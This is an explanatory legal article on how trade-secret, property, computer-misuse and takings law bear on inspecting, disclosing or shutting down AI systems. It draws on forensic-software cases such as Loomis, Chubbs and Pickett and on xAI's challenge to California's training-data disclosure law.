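# How property and trade-secret law may shield AI systems from inspection or shutdown

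## What the law protects in an AI system, and who might need to get past it

The law protects an AI system as valuable business property. Trade-secret law covers the information inside the system. Computer misuse statutes and penalties for sabotage cover the machines that run it, and in the United States the Constitution limits what the government may take without paying. These protections belong to the owner and rest on the system's economic value, not on any duty people may have to the AI system itself.

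Other people sometimes have good reason to get past an owner's legal rights over an AI system. A defendant may want to examine the software that prosecutors used as evidence, or a regulator may want to know how a developer tested a model for dangerous abilities. Governments may also want a model switched off. In June 2026, a US order took two frontier models (the most capable of their day) offline. How much the owner's rights hinder outsiders depends heavily on whether they want to publish information about the system, inspect it in confidence, or shut it down.

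### Who owns what in a hosted model

Anthropic's AI model Claude runs partly on another company's machines. Anthropic rents all the computing capacity of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data center with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, under a deal it announced in *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*. The site, in Memphis, Tennessee, was originally meant to power xAI, Elon Musk's rival AI venture, according to The Standard's *Musk's SpaceX strikes data center deal with Anthropic*. The expanded deal costs Anthropic $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). Either side can end it on 90 days' notice, according to SpaceX's stock-market filing, quoted in Willison (2026).

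The most valuable thing on those chips is a copy of Claude's model weights. Weights are the numbers that make up an AI model. The model learns them in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run it. Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models' weights protected databases?* describes a finished language model as two files, a simple one that defines the architecture and a much larger one that holds the weights. Computers produce the larger file over a long and expensive training run, and nobody writes it by hand.

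Anthropic keeps its rights in the weights when it loads them onto rented hardware. The chips and the building belong to SpaceX, or to whichever financiers and landlords SpaceX leases from, and Anthropic has only a contractual right to use them. Subscribers, in turn, have only contractual permission to send requests to Claude. Anthropic can withdraw that permission under its terms, and subscribers never receive a copy of the model.

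That last feature makes Claude a hosted model, meaning that it runs on servers its developer controls (here by contract) and the developer can cut off access. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, as Meta has done with versions of Llama. Anyone who has downloaded a copy can keep running it whatever Meta later decides.

When different companies own the hardware and the model, they also have different powers to stop or inspect the system. SpaceX could cut the electricity to Colossus 1 without reading the weights, but Claude would keep running elsewhere with less capacity, since Anthropic also has computing agreements with Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic can stop the service at every site at once, and it can lawfully give an inspector the weights. Having the weights in its building does not give SpaceX the right to share them.

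### The legal test for a trade secret

Federal law defines a trade secret as information that has economic value because it is secret and that its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep secret. The definition, which the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 amended, appears in the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2021) for the chapter on trade secrets. It covers all forms of business, scientific and technical information, including compilations, methods, processes and code. The information must have "independent economic value, actual or potential" because others who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. The Ninth Circuit's *Trade Secret—Defined*, a model instruction for juries in the western states, divides the definition into three findings: actual secrecy, reasonable measures, and value that comes from the secrecy.

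European Union law defines a trade secret in nearly the same way. Under Article 2 of *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), usually known as the Trade Secrets Directive, information qualifies if people in the relevant field do not generally know it or have ready access to it, it has commercial value because it is secret, and the person lawfully in control of it has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

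Claude's weights easily meet the definition's value requirement, since a competitor who had them could run the model without paying to train it. The requirement to take reasonable measures to keep them secret needs more thought when the landlord is also a competitor. SpaceX's filing mentions its own AI model, Grok 5, which was then in training at the neighboring Colossus II. A developer in Anthropic's position would want contract terms and technical controls that keep the landlord's staff away from the weights. The law does not require perfect security. Courts give great weight to passwords, cybersecurity and restrictive terms of use, according to *Common Questions on AI and Trade Secrecy* (2025), a post on the intellectual-property law blog Written Description. Information that a user can extract from a model with a few simple prompts is much harder to defend. OpenEvidence has sued over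 alleged attempts to extract its system prompt, the standing instructions that guide a model's replies, which it calls a "crown jewel" trade secret.

Developers can claim trade-secret protection for more than weights and prompts. Hattingh (2025), in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, adds research ideas, business strategies and knowledge of what does not work. Even the fact that a developer has achieved a certain capability could qualify, if the developer treats it as secret and would lose a competitive edge if it were released. Often nobody knows whether such a claim is valid until a court rules on it. Until then, a company has a strong incentive to assert the claim, and a regulator or journalist has to decide whether challenging it is worth a lawsuit.

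### Why AI companies rely on secrecy

Copyright, the obvious alternative, protects software only if it has a human author. In the leading American case, the Copyright Office refused to register "A Recent Entrance to Paradise", a picture generated autonomously by a program that the computer scientist Stephen Thaler built. A federal appeals court upheld the refusal, and on March 2, 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal (Bomboy, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*, 2026). The Court can still take up the question in a later case (Morgan Lewis, *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted*, 2026).

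Lawyers mostly extend that rule to weights, although weights are neither pictures nor the output of a finished model. Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, argues that a mathematical training process lacks the human authorship that copyright requires. Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), a guide for practitioners, also considers copyright in trained weights unlikely. Copyright may still cover the code, configuration files and documentation that people wrote for the model. It gives a developer little control over the training data, much of which other people wrote, but the developer can keep secret which sources it chose and how it cleaned and combined them.

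Patents fit badly for different reasons. A patent gives an inventor exclusive rights for a limited term in return for publishing how the invention works, and publication can come within 18 months of filing. The applicant must define a specific invention and show that it is more than an abstract idea. On the reading in Chambers, bare numbers do not fall into any category that US patent law covers, so model weights are a poor candidate. Much of what makes one model better than another is not a definable invention. Musser points to data curation, spending on computing, management technique and accumulated know-how. Even a developer with a patentable algorithm might hesitate, because it could rarely tell whether a competitor was using the algorithm inside a closed system. Written Description gives this as one reason to prefer secrecy, along with the chance of protection that outlasts a patent.

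Publication ends a trade secret, but not a patent or a copyright. Trade-secret law also does not prevent a competitor from working the secret out, because the U.S. Code expressly excludes reverse engineering and independent derivation from its list of improper means. Outsiders can learn a great deal about an AI model from its behavior. In distillation, an outsider trains a smaller model on the inputs and outputs of a larger one and reproduces much of its behavior at far lower cost. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to resist even modest disclosures, apart from any wish to avoid scrutiny.

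### Whom each protection binds

Trade-secret law mainly lets an owner sue people who acquire a secret by theft, bribery or espionage, or who learn it under a duty of confidence and disclose it without consent. The criminal offenses are narrower. Under the theft provision in the U.S. Code's *Economic espionage* and neighboring sections, prosecutors must show that the defendant intended to convert the secret to the economic benefit of someone other than the owner, and intended or knew that the owner would be injured. The maximum sentence is ten years, or fifteen under a separate offense for those who act to benefit a foreign government. An employee who gives documents to a newspaper out of alarm may therefore fall outside the theft offense but still face a ruinous civil suit.

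This body of law gives owners surprisingly little protection against government by itself. The same chapter exempts "any otherwise lawful activity" of federal, state and local bodies. An agency still needs a power to inspect from some other statute, but if it has one, the owner cannot use the chapter to stop it. The EU's trade-secrets directive similarly leaves intact the rules that require companies to reveal information, including trade secrets, to the public or to authorities, according to a summary by the European Parliament.

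Owners can also invoke secrecy against the state through constitutional law and through exemptions that legislators write into disclosure laws. The four state AI bills that Hattingh examined in 2025 all let developers redact trade secrets from the safety documents they had to publish. In court, owners rely on the rules of evidence, which can excuse a witness from revealing a trade secret. Under these rules, a judge can also issue a protective order, which lets named people see secret material on condition that they keep it secret.

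An owner can bring a constitutional claim under the Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause, which forbids taking private property for public use without just compensation. The clause binds the federal government and, through the Fourteenth Amendment, the states, but it gives an owner no claim against a private leaker. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a dispute over pesticide data, the Supreme Court held that trade secrets count as property under the clause. Whether a given rule amounts to a taking is a separate, unsettled question, which xAI raised in its challenge to California's training-data law. Treating trade secrets as property is less accepted abroad. European legal systems do not recognize them as an exclusive intellectual property right, as Kilic (2024) explains in *Into Uncharted Waters*, and American negotiators failed in the 1990s to have them described as property in the world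 trade agreement on intellectual property.

Computer misuse law makes it a crime, and often grounds for a civil suit, to access or damage a computer system without authorization. It applies to nearly everyone who lacks permission, including a well-meaning researcher and an employee who goes beyond the access their job allows. For Claude on Colossus 1, Anthropic could give permission for its accounts and software, and SpaceX could give it for the underlying machines. The main federal statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, exempts lawfully authorized investigations by law-enforcement agencies, so it hinders private testers much more than the police.

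Governments designate facilities and systems as critical infrastructure when they consider them vital to security, the economy or public health. The resulting duties fall mostly on the operator, who may have to meet security standards or report incidents, while public agencies help defend the site. The designation may make it harder for a government to justify closing a data center, because officials have already declared that the public depends on the service, but it does not in itself forbid closure.

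Sabotage laws punish deliberate damage to particular kinds of property, such as power systems, communications lines and defense material. They apply to people who act without lawful authority and have no general exemption for good intentions, even for an engineer who wrecks a cooling system because the model seems dangerous. An official who disconnects the same equipment under a valid order has that authority.

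### Publishing, inspecting and shutting down

Public disclosure, meaning release to everyone, ends information's status as a trade secret, and no court can make the information secret again. Owners therefore have a stronger objection to public disclosure than to any other kind. Their objection is strongest for weights, because publishing them would turn a hosted model into an open-weight one. Much of what the public might want to know about a model is far less sensitive. For instance, a developer could publish the result of a safety test without revealing the method.

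In a confidential inspection, a regulator, court or auditor examines the system under a duty not to pass the information on. This preserves the trade secret and most of the owner's economic interest in it, although the information could still leak, or an inspector could later go to work for a competitor. The law already has ways to reduce these risks, such as protective orders and the federal Trade Secrets Act, which makes it a crime for federal employees to release, without legal authority, trade secrets they learn on the job. However, confidentiality may also prevent an inspector who finds a serious danger from describing it to the people who face it.

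A shutdown order is a binding government instruction to stop running a model or cut off access to it. The owner can comply without revealing the weights or anything else, so trade-secret law gives the owner almost no argument against the order. An owner who wants to resist has to claim that the agency lacks the power to issue it, followed the wrong procedure, or owes compensation for the lost business. Private parties can sometimes achieve part of the same result by contract. SpaceX can end Anthropic's use of its machines with only 90 days' notice, while a government would need a legal power to force the same outcome.

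A regulator will usually want to inspect a system first, and it more often lacks the statutory power to do so than faces an obstacle in the owner's property right. An outside auditor normally cannot compel anyone and needs either the developer's consent or a law that requires the developer to cooperate. Without either, the auditor can still study how the product behaves from an ordinary account. EU law treats observing and testing a publicly available product as a lawful way to acquire information, according to WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, though a developer's terms of use may forbid it.

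Whistleblowers already know the secret and owe the owner a duty to keep it. Federal law protects them from trade-secret liability if they disclose the secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. That immunity does not cover disclosures to the press, and it may not cover an employee who reports a danger that breaks no law.

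An emergency authority, such as a security agency facing a model that is helping attackers break into hospitals, mainly needs to act quickly and direct its order to the right party. It can act without learning how the model works. An order to SpaceX would shut down one data center, while an order to Anthropic would cover Claude wherever Anthropic runs it. If Anthropic had published the weights, neither order would affect the copies already on other people's machines.

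## Secret software in criminal trials

American criminal courts have the longest record of owners using secrecy to block inspection of an algorithm. Prosecutors rely on software to measure the alcohol on a driver's breath or match a suspect to a trace of DNA, and judges also consult software before sentencing. When defendants have asked how these programs work, vendors have often replied that this is a trade secret. Judges have mostly accepted that reply, although the few inspections that went ahead revealed faults.

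### The risk score in Loomis

Eric Loomis went to prison in Wisconsin after a judge consulted a risk score whose formula neither of them had seen. Prosecutors accused Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. His sentencing report included an assessment from COMPAS, a program that compares a defendant's history with data on other offenders and rates the risk of new crimes from one to ten. He scored as high risk on all three of its scales, and the judge cited the assessment, among other reasons, in ruling out probation.

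Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, would not disclose how the program weighed each factor. Loomis argued that this violated due process, because defendants have a right to a sentence based on accurate information and he could not check the score without the weights. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin disagreed in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). It reasoned that Loomis had seen everything the sentencing judge saw, could verify the 21 questions and answers about his criminal history, and could dispute the resulting scores.

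That reasoning addresses only errors in the inputs. A defendant can point out that the report miscounts his arrests, but he cannot tell whether the formula gives arrests too much weight. The two sides in Loomis could not even agree on how COMPAS used gender. Loomis's lawyers argued that it counted gender as a risk factor, while the state said it only compared men with other men.

The justices limited the use of the score and left the formula secret. Judges may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and the sentencing report must warn them that the formula is secret and that nobody has validated COMPAS on a Wisconsin population. Loomis's sentence stood because the judge had said he would have imposed the same one without the score. Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but called the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS "a significant problem".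 The justices had repeatedly asked both sides how it worked and got few answers, and over her dissent they had rejected a brief from Northpointe on the subject. They did not discuss letting an expert examine the formula under a protective order. The European Union's highest court later endorsed that kind of confidential review in a dispute over a credit score.

### Chubbs and the privilege to refuse

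In some states, a rule of evidence called the trade-secret privilege excuses owners from revealing trade secrets. California grants the privilege if doing so "will not tend to conceal fraud or otherwise work injustice", and New Jersey's statute is almost identical.

The California privilege was an obstacle for Martell Chubbs, whom police arrested in 2012 for the 1977 murder of a 17-year-old in Long Beach. His lawyer said that DNA was the only evidence connecting him to the victim. One laboratory found that Chubbs matched a profile that about one in 10,000 African Americans would share. Prosecutors then sent the sample to Cybergenetics, a Pittsburgh company that sells TrueAllele, a program for probabilistic genotyping. This statistical method is used for samples that are too small or too mixed for ordinary DNA analysis. It produces a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable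 the laboratory's data would be if the suspect had contributed DNA than if an unrelated person had. Mark Perlin, who co-founded the company, reported a match 1.62 quintillion times more probable than a coincidence.

Chubbs asked for the source code, the human-readable instructions that make up the program. The trial judge ordered Perlin to produce it and offered a protective order. When prosecutors still refused to hand it over, the judge barred the TrueAllele results from the trial. This is a strong sanction because a vendor's product loses much of its value if juries can't hear the results. Few outside inspectors have a sanction this strong.

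In *The People v. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County* (2015), usually called *Chubbs*, the California Court of Appeal overturned the order to produce the code. The judges applied a test from civil cases. Once the owner establishes that information is a trade secret, the party seeking it must make a "particularized showing" that it is relevant and necessary. The owner has to explain why a protective order would not be enough only after that showing is made. Chubbs's DNA expert had called the code the only satisfactory way to check the analysis, but had not explained what he would do with it. The defense already had the patent documents, manuals and published articles. The judges also held that the constitutional right to confront witnesses does not extend to disclosure of privileged material before trial.

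Chubbs pleaded no contest in 2016, for a term of seven years and eight months, according to Cybergenetics (2022). The company's slides also compare nine methods and program versions on the data from his case. All nine pointed toward Chubbs, but the ratios ran from ten thousand to more than a quintillion, and two versions of the same program differed by a factor of more than a thousand. Modeling choices therefore greatly affect the number a jury hears. Parameters, such as the one for genetic diversity in the population, can also change the ratio substantially, according to *Adversarial Scrutiny of Evidentiary Statistical Software* (2022).

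### How Pickett won access to the same program

Six years after Chubbs, the Appellate Division of the Superior Court of New Jersey ordered an inspection of TrueAllele in *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021). Police had arrested Pickett after a shooting in Jersey City that killed one person and wounded a ten-year-old girl. Ordinary DNA analysis tied him to a ski mask but could not handle the samples from the guns. TrueAllele identified him as a source of the DNA on a revolver. No New Jersey court had ruled on the program, so the trial judge held a hearing on its reliability, and Pickett asked for the source code before his lawyers cross-examined Perlin.

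TrueAllele has about 170,000 lines of code. Perlin estimated that reading it at ten lines an hour would take about eight and a half years. Cybergenetics was willing to show it to a defense expert, but the two sides could not agree on terms.

| | Cybergenetics' terms | The defense's proposed order |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Supervised, filmed reading on a stand-alone computer | A stand-alone computer from Cybergenetics, on which the expert can use the necessary software |
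| Notes | By hand only | Notes, excerpts and screenshots for the expert's report |
| Experts | None with an interest in competing products | None with an interest in competing products |
| Breach | Automatic liability of $1,000,000 | Civil and criminal sanctions |

The state also wanted the defense to carry $3,000,000 of liability insurance. Nathaniel Adams, the systems engineer who advised Pickett's lawyers, did not believe any expert would accept automatic liability. He also objected that he could not check the program properly without running it. Cybergenetics dropped a demand that the expert surrender his notes, but it kept the liability clause and the rule allowing only pen and paper. The trial judge sided with the state.

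The appeals judges reversed. They held that a defendant who shows a particularized need for the source code and development records of novel DNA software may examine them under a protective order. A trial judge should consider whether the request has a rational basis (including expert support), how specific it is, how the court can protect the company's secrets, and any other factors unique to the case.

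As written, this test is close to California's. Pickett passed it largely because Adams, who had already reviewed the code of two other DNA programs, could explain in a 24-page declaration what he needed and why. A defendant must justify looking for defects in code he has never seen, which is much easier with an expert who has found defects in a rival product. Chubbs had no such expert, and the most damaging of those code reviews had not yet taken place.

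The judges in Pickett also gave little weight to the evidence that had satisfied other courts. Perlin cited more than thirty validation studies, in which laboratories tested the program on DNA samples. Only seven had appeared in peer-reviewed journals, and Perlin had written six of those. None examined whether the code correctly carried out the published method. Eighteen courts had refused to order access to TrueAllele's code, but the judges called this line of rulings a "house of cards". Many of those courts had relied on a 2012 Pennsylvania decision that cited two studies by Perlin and his colleagues.

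They also had a technical reason. An expert can compare a breathalyzer's reading with a blood test, but a likelihood ratio has no true value to compare it with, so examining the code is the closest substitute. New Jersey's supreme court had ordered a breathalyzer maker to disclose its code in an earlier case, and outside reviewers found errors even in that code.

For the terms of disclosure, the judges pointed to the model protective order of the federal court in Northern California, which hears some of the most valuable patent cases in the world. The order lets experts print portions of source code and contains no automatic fine. The judges left the details to the trial court, which could punish a breach as contempt. The state's lawyer conceded that disclosure would not prejudice the prosecution. In United States v. Ellis, a federal court also ordered Cybergenetics to disclose its code to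 the defense.

### What experts found in New York's software

The review that helped Pickett most was of a program that a public agency had written. New York City's Office of Chief Medical Examiner used its Forensic Statistical Tool in about 1,350 criminal investigations between 2011 and 2017. The office refused for over five years to let defense experts review the program, even under a protective order, according to *The Right To Confront Your Accusers* by Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues. A federal judge ordered access in 2016. The experts, including Adams, found a function called CheckFrequencyForRemoval that contradicted the method the office had described in testimony and publications.

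The program calculates a likelihood ratio at each of 15 places in the genome, called loci, and multiplies the results. A ratio above 1 is evidence against the suspect, and a ratio below 1 is evidence in the suspect's favor. The undisclosed function dropped a locus whenever the frequencies of the gene variants observed there added up to 97 percent or more in any of four reference populations. Suppose three loci give ratios of 20, 10 and 0.02. Their product is 4, which the office would call "limited" support for the prosecution's hypothesis. Without the third locus, the product is 200, or "strong" support. Dropping a locus that incriminated the suspect would instead lower the product.

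Matthews and colleagues ran the program with and without the function on 439 DNA mixtures from the office's own validation study. The function removed data from 104 mixtures (23.7 percent). They then compared 40 of the affected mixtures with 700 people whose DNA was not in them, and found the function skewed results toward wrongly including such people. They found no evidence that anyone had meant to disadvantage the defense. The office had changed the program in 2011, soon after its launch, without telling the state commission that had approved it. An assistant director later said the change had not affected the program's methodology.

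*Probabilistic genotyping code review and testing* (2022) gives a milder account. It describes the function as undesirable but its effect as small, and argues that the function doesn't systematically help the prosecution because the direction of the error depends on how common the suspect's gene variants are. That may be right on average, but an error that evens out across 1,350 investigations can still mislead a jury in one of them. The paper also says experts found the problem by testing and then traced it to the code. If so, Adams had good reason to insist on running TrueAllele as well as reading its code.

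In the New York case, disclosure went beyond confidential inspection. At the request of the news organization ProPublica and a Yale law clinic, the judge unsealed the experts' findings and the code, and ProPublica published both. The medical examiner's office also announced that it would phase out the program.

### Whether protective orders are enough

The legal scholar Rebecca Wexler argues that criminal courts do not need a trade-secret privilege, because a protective order can keep the secret away from competitors while the defense examines it. Tashea also opposes the privilege in *Trade secret privilege is bad for criminal justice*, using Chubbs as an example. Practice in civil lawsuits supports their position. Software companies that sue each other often have to show their source code to the other side's experts, even though the other side may be a direct rival, whereas a murder defendant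 does not compete with the company that makes the DNA software.

To limit the risk of a leak, California's statute lets judges restrict the code to the lawyers and their staff, make the defendant view it at counsel's office, check an expert's employment history and close the courtroom while witnesses discuss it. Without the trade-secret privilege, a defendant would still have to show that the code was relevant, but the vendor could no longer withhold relevant code altogether.

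Vendors reply that a protective order cannot undo a leak. Perlin told the California court that Cybergenetics had spent millions of dollars over 20 years on TrueAllele, and that anyone with the source code could easily copy it. In Pickett, he said that at least ten other groups had developed similar software. New York's code became public through a judge's order rather than a leak, and the city had built the program for its own laboratory. A commercial vendor could still reasonably worry that a judge who seals its code today might unseal it later.

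Perlin also argued that the code was so large that reading it would reveal little. The New Jersey judges instead concluded from its size that a supervised visit with a notepad was not a serious inspection. Even when the defense wins access, few poor defendants can pay for months of expert work.

The vendors' best argument is that testing can find errors without anyone outside the company seeing the code. The guidelines for DNA laboratories call for testing but not code review, and the judges in Pickett accepted that testing had first exposed the errors in STRmix, TrueAllele's main competitor. STRmix (2021) objected that some of the outside briefs in that case misdescribed its record.

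However, the quality of the testing is open to doubt. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) examined five laboratories' validation reports on DNA software against the national standard. All five could pass as compliant, yet no laboratory used the failures it observed to set limits on the software's use, and the reports left out details that an outsider would need to verify them. Adams co-wrote both this study and the New York one, so the critics' evidence, like the vendor's, comes from a small group of people. One federal judge counted compliance with the standard in favor of admitting results, while others excluded results from samples outside the range that the laboratory had tested. STRmix alone had been used in more than 690,000 cases worldwide by March 2025.

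In 2019, Representative Mark Takano of California introduced a bill to abolish the privilege in criminal cases, according to the Office of Rep. Mark Takano's *Rep. Takano Introduces the Justice in Forensic Algorithms Act* (2019). He reintroduced it in 2021 and 2024. The U.S. Congress' *Justice in Forensic Algorithms Act of 2024* (2024) would have barred anyone from using a trade-secret privilege to withhold relevant evidence from criminal proceedings "in the United States courts" and set up a federal testing program for forensic software. It went to two House committees and lapsed when that Congress ended. The ban would probably have applied only in federal courts, and Loomis, Chubbs and Pickett were all state cases.

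## xAI's challenge to California's training-data law

Chubbs and Pickett wanted their experts to examine software in confidence. California's AB 2013 instead requires AI developers to publish facts about their training data on their websites, where competitors can read them. xAI, which develops the Grok models, sued in December 2025 to block the law. It had not succeeded by late November 2026, but no court had decided whether a more demanding disclosure law would violate the Constitution.

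### What developers must publish

AB 2013 covers generative AI systems, free or paid, that Californians can use and that developers have released or substantially modified since January 1, 2022. *Civil Code section 3111*, as published by Public.Law, requires the developer to post a "high-level summary of the datasets used in the development" of the system. The first deadline was January 1, 2026.

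*Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists twelve topics that the summary must address. Developers must name the sources or owners of the datasets, explain how the data serve the system's purpose, and give the types of data points and their number, which can be a general range. They must say whether the data include intellectual property, personal information or aggregate consumer information, and whether they bought or licensed the datasets. They must also report any cleaning of the data, when they collected the data and first used them, and whether they used synthetic (computer-generated) data. The law exempts systems that serve only security, aircraft operation or national defense.

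Nobody has settled how detailed a "high-level summary" must be. According to the law firm Ervin Cohen & Jessup, legislators chose the phrase over a stricter requirement to give a "description of each dataset". The firm infers that they knew a developer's choice of datasets might itself be proprietary, but it doubts that a single collective summary would satisfy the statute. AB 2013 has no exemption for trade secrets, as the law firm Crowell & Moring points out in *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026*. SB 53, California's safety law for frontier models, lets developers redact trade secrets. AB 2013 also sets no penalties of its own, and Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, expects the state attorney general to enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law.

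The summaries that developers have posted reveal little. OpenAI groups the data for all its systems into public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. It says it began collecting around 2018. An illustrator cannot tell from this whether OpenAI trained a model on a particular drawing. Popular AI notes that the statute does not expressly require a searchable list of works.

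### What xAI says it would lose

xAI's complaint of December 29, 2025 called AB 2013 a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The company asked the court to declare the law unconstitutional and permanently forbid the attorney general to enforce it, according to Goodwin (2026). In January it also asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would have suspended enforcement while the lawsuit continued. It argued that California was taking its trade secrets without paying, forcing it to speak, and using terms too vague to follow.

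*Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) claims as trade secrets the sources and sizes of xAI's datasets and its methods of cleaning them. In the motion's example, many developers might collect court opinions from the courts' own websites, but one that also used Justia, a legal-information site, might get material its rivals lacked. Rivals that learned of this source could collect the same material. To show that it took reasonable measures to protect its secrets, xAI described confidentiality agreements, access limits based on role and time, and simulated security breaches.

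On December 30, the day after it sued, xAI posted its own summary, which it says reveals no trade secrets. If California accepts that summary, xAI has lost nothing, so its property claim depends on the state demanding more detail and on that detail being both secret and valuable. Sokhansanj argues that if the attorney general treats the summaries from OpenAI and Anthropic as sufficient, xAI would probably have to show why complying would force it to reveal trade secrets when its competitors complied without revealing theirs.

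### What the Supreme Court decided in Monsanto

xAI's property claim relies on *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*. Pesticide makers had to give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) health, safety and environmental data before they could sell a product. The agency could then use one company's data to assess a competitor's application, and it could release some of the data to the public. Monsanto argued that both practices took its property. The Supreme Court agreed that the data were property, because Missouri law protected them as trade secrets. It then looked at what federal pesticide law had promised when Monsanto submitted them.

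| When Monsanto submitted the data | What pesticide law provided | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 22, 1972 | Nothing about secrecy | No taking |
| October 22, 1972 to September 30, 1978 | Secrecy for data marked as trade secrets, and no use for competitors without consent | A taking, if the EPA broke those terms without adequate compensation |
| From October 1, 1978 | Public release of safety data, and use for competitors on stated terms | No taking, if the EPA kept to those terms |

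The Court did not hold that every forced disclosure of a trade secret is a taking. Even for the middle period, it lifted a lower court's injunction because Monsanto could sue the federal government for compensation, and an owner who can be compensated usually cannot block the government's action.

Musser limits the Monsanto holding to the period in which the statute promised secrecy. The passages xAI quotes about how disclosure destroys a secret's value are accurate, but they did not decide the outcome on their own. The Court looked to the law in force when Monsanto submitted its data, so data developed in 1977 but submitted in 1979 fell under the less favorable rules. Sokhansanj incorrectly says the test depends on the law in force when the owner developed the information.

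AB 2013 does not fit any of the three periods well. xAI never gave its data to California under a promise of secrecy, and it does not need a state registration to offer Grok. The nearest comparison may be the first period, when pesticide law did not address disclosure. The Court reasoned that a company in a heavily regulated industry that had long been a focus of public concern should have foreseen that the government might favor disclosure. It also refused to treat the federal Trade Secrets Act, which punishes officials for unauthorized leaks, as a promise of secrecy. That weakens xAI's argument that ordinary trade-secret statutes entitled it to expect protection against the state. However, Monsanto chose to hand over its data in return for permission to sell pesticides, while xAI kept its data to itself.

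### The two tests and the tobacco case

A regulation can amount to a taking under either of two tests. Under the total-loss test, a rule is automatically a taking if it eliminates "all economically beneficial use" of the property. If some value remains, courts consider three factors from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. City of New York* (1978): how much economic harm the rule does, whether it upsets the reasonable expectations behind the owner's investment, and whether the government's action resembles an outright seizure. The Court decided *Monsanto* on the second factor.

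xAI also relies on a different automatic rule, from *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021). There the Supreme Court held that California took farmers' property by giving union organizers a right to enter their land. xAI argues that compelled publication similarly destroys its right to exclude competitors from its secrets. Musser considers automatic rules other than the total-loss test largely irrelevant to trade secrets.

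According to Musser, a court has only once struck down a whole statute for taking trade secrets without compensation, in *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002). The First Circuit, the federal appeals court for most of New England, invalidated a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to tell the state what they added to each brand, in order of quantity. The state could publish the lists if it had a reasonable scientific basis for thinking that doing so could reduce health risks.

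The two judges in the majority disagreed about why the law was invalid. Judge Bruce Selya thought that publishing the recipes would completely destroy the companies' property, so the law failed automatically. Judge Juan Torruella applied the Penn Central factors. He found that the economic harm could be "potentially tremendous" because the lists would make it much easier to copy a brand. He also found that the state should have to show "more than a possible beneficial effect" before destroying valuable secrets. Massachusetts had also provided no way to compensate the companies. Because each theory had only one vote, later courts have no agreed rule to follow, and the decision does not bind courts in California.

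### Applying the tests to a summary and a recipe

Suppose a developer publishes a general summary of its training data, stating that it used public web pages, licensed news archives, users' conversations and synthetic text, that it collected these trillions of words since 2023, and that it removed duplicates. Competitors already know that developers train models this way, so the summary reveals no trade secret and neither test applies. That could change if the summary named an unusual source. According to Popular AI, xAI argued in its appeal that even a partial account of sources could tip off rivals.

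Now suppose the law requires the developer to name each data source, state its share of the training mix, describe the filters, and give the order in which the data was used in training. The result of the total-loss test then depends on how a court defines the property. If the property is the secret itself, publication destroys all of it, as Judge Selya reasoned. If it is the dataset or the finished model, much of its value survives, because the developer can still train on the data and sell access to the model.

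The Penn Central factors do not entirely avoid the problem, but the Monsanto decision helps the developer on the first factor, economic harm. The Court called it irrelevant that the company could still use its own data after disclosure, because the harm was the loss of its advantage over competitors. A rival that obtained a full recipe could skip years of experiments on which data to use and how to combine them, so the harm could be very large.

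The strength of xAI's expectation of secrecy depends partly on timing. xAI began work on its models in the spring of 2023, legislators introduced AB 2013 in January 2024, and the governor signed it that September. By then xAI had released Grok-1 and Grok-2. It released Grok-3 and Grok-4 in 2025, knowing that a disclosure duty was coming. Its expectation of secrecy is therefore stronger for the early models, although it may have reused much of their data in the later ones. Even in 2025, xAI could reasonably have read "high-level summary" as requiring much less than a detailed account of how it built its datasets.

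On the character of the government's action, xAI argues that AB 2013 mainly helps competitors, because consumers care about how a model performs and cannot judge a list of datasets. xAI concludes that the law has no public purpose. That is hard to reconcile with Monsanto, where the Court accepted that letting competitors use a company's data could serve the public by avoiding duplicate research. Still, a state would need a better reason to demand a recipe than to demand a summary. The state might say that outside researchers need the detail to look for biased or illegal material, but it would have to explain why a confidential inspection would not be enough. A law that demanded the recipe without compensation would probably have failed under either opinion in the tobacco case.

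### The Oregon drug-price case

California's courts follow a different precedent, *PhRMA v. Stolfi*, which the Ninth Circuit decided in August 2025. The case concerned an Oregon law that requires drug companies to disclose when and why their prices change, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Oregon Drug Pricing Transparency Law Remains In Effect*. PhRMA, the drug companies' trade association, had persuaded a trial judge in 2024 that the law was unconstitutional. The Ninth Circuit overturned that decision, with one judge dissenting in part.

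The majority made trade-secret takings claims harder to win. xAI's *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026), which asks the Supreme Court to hear PhRMA's appeal, says the majority refused to apply the automatic rules to intangible property. The majority also held that drug companies lacked a reasonable expectation of secrecy because their industry is "highly regulated." It found, on the third Penn Central factor, that Oregon had not physically invaded anyone's property.

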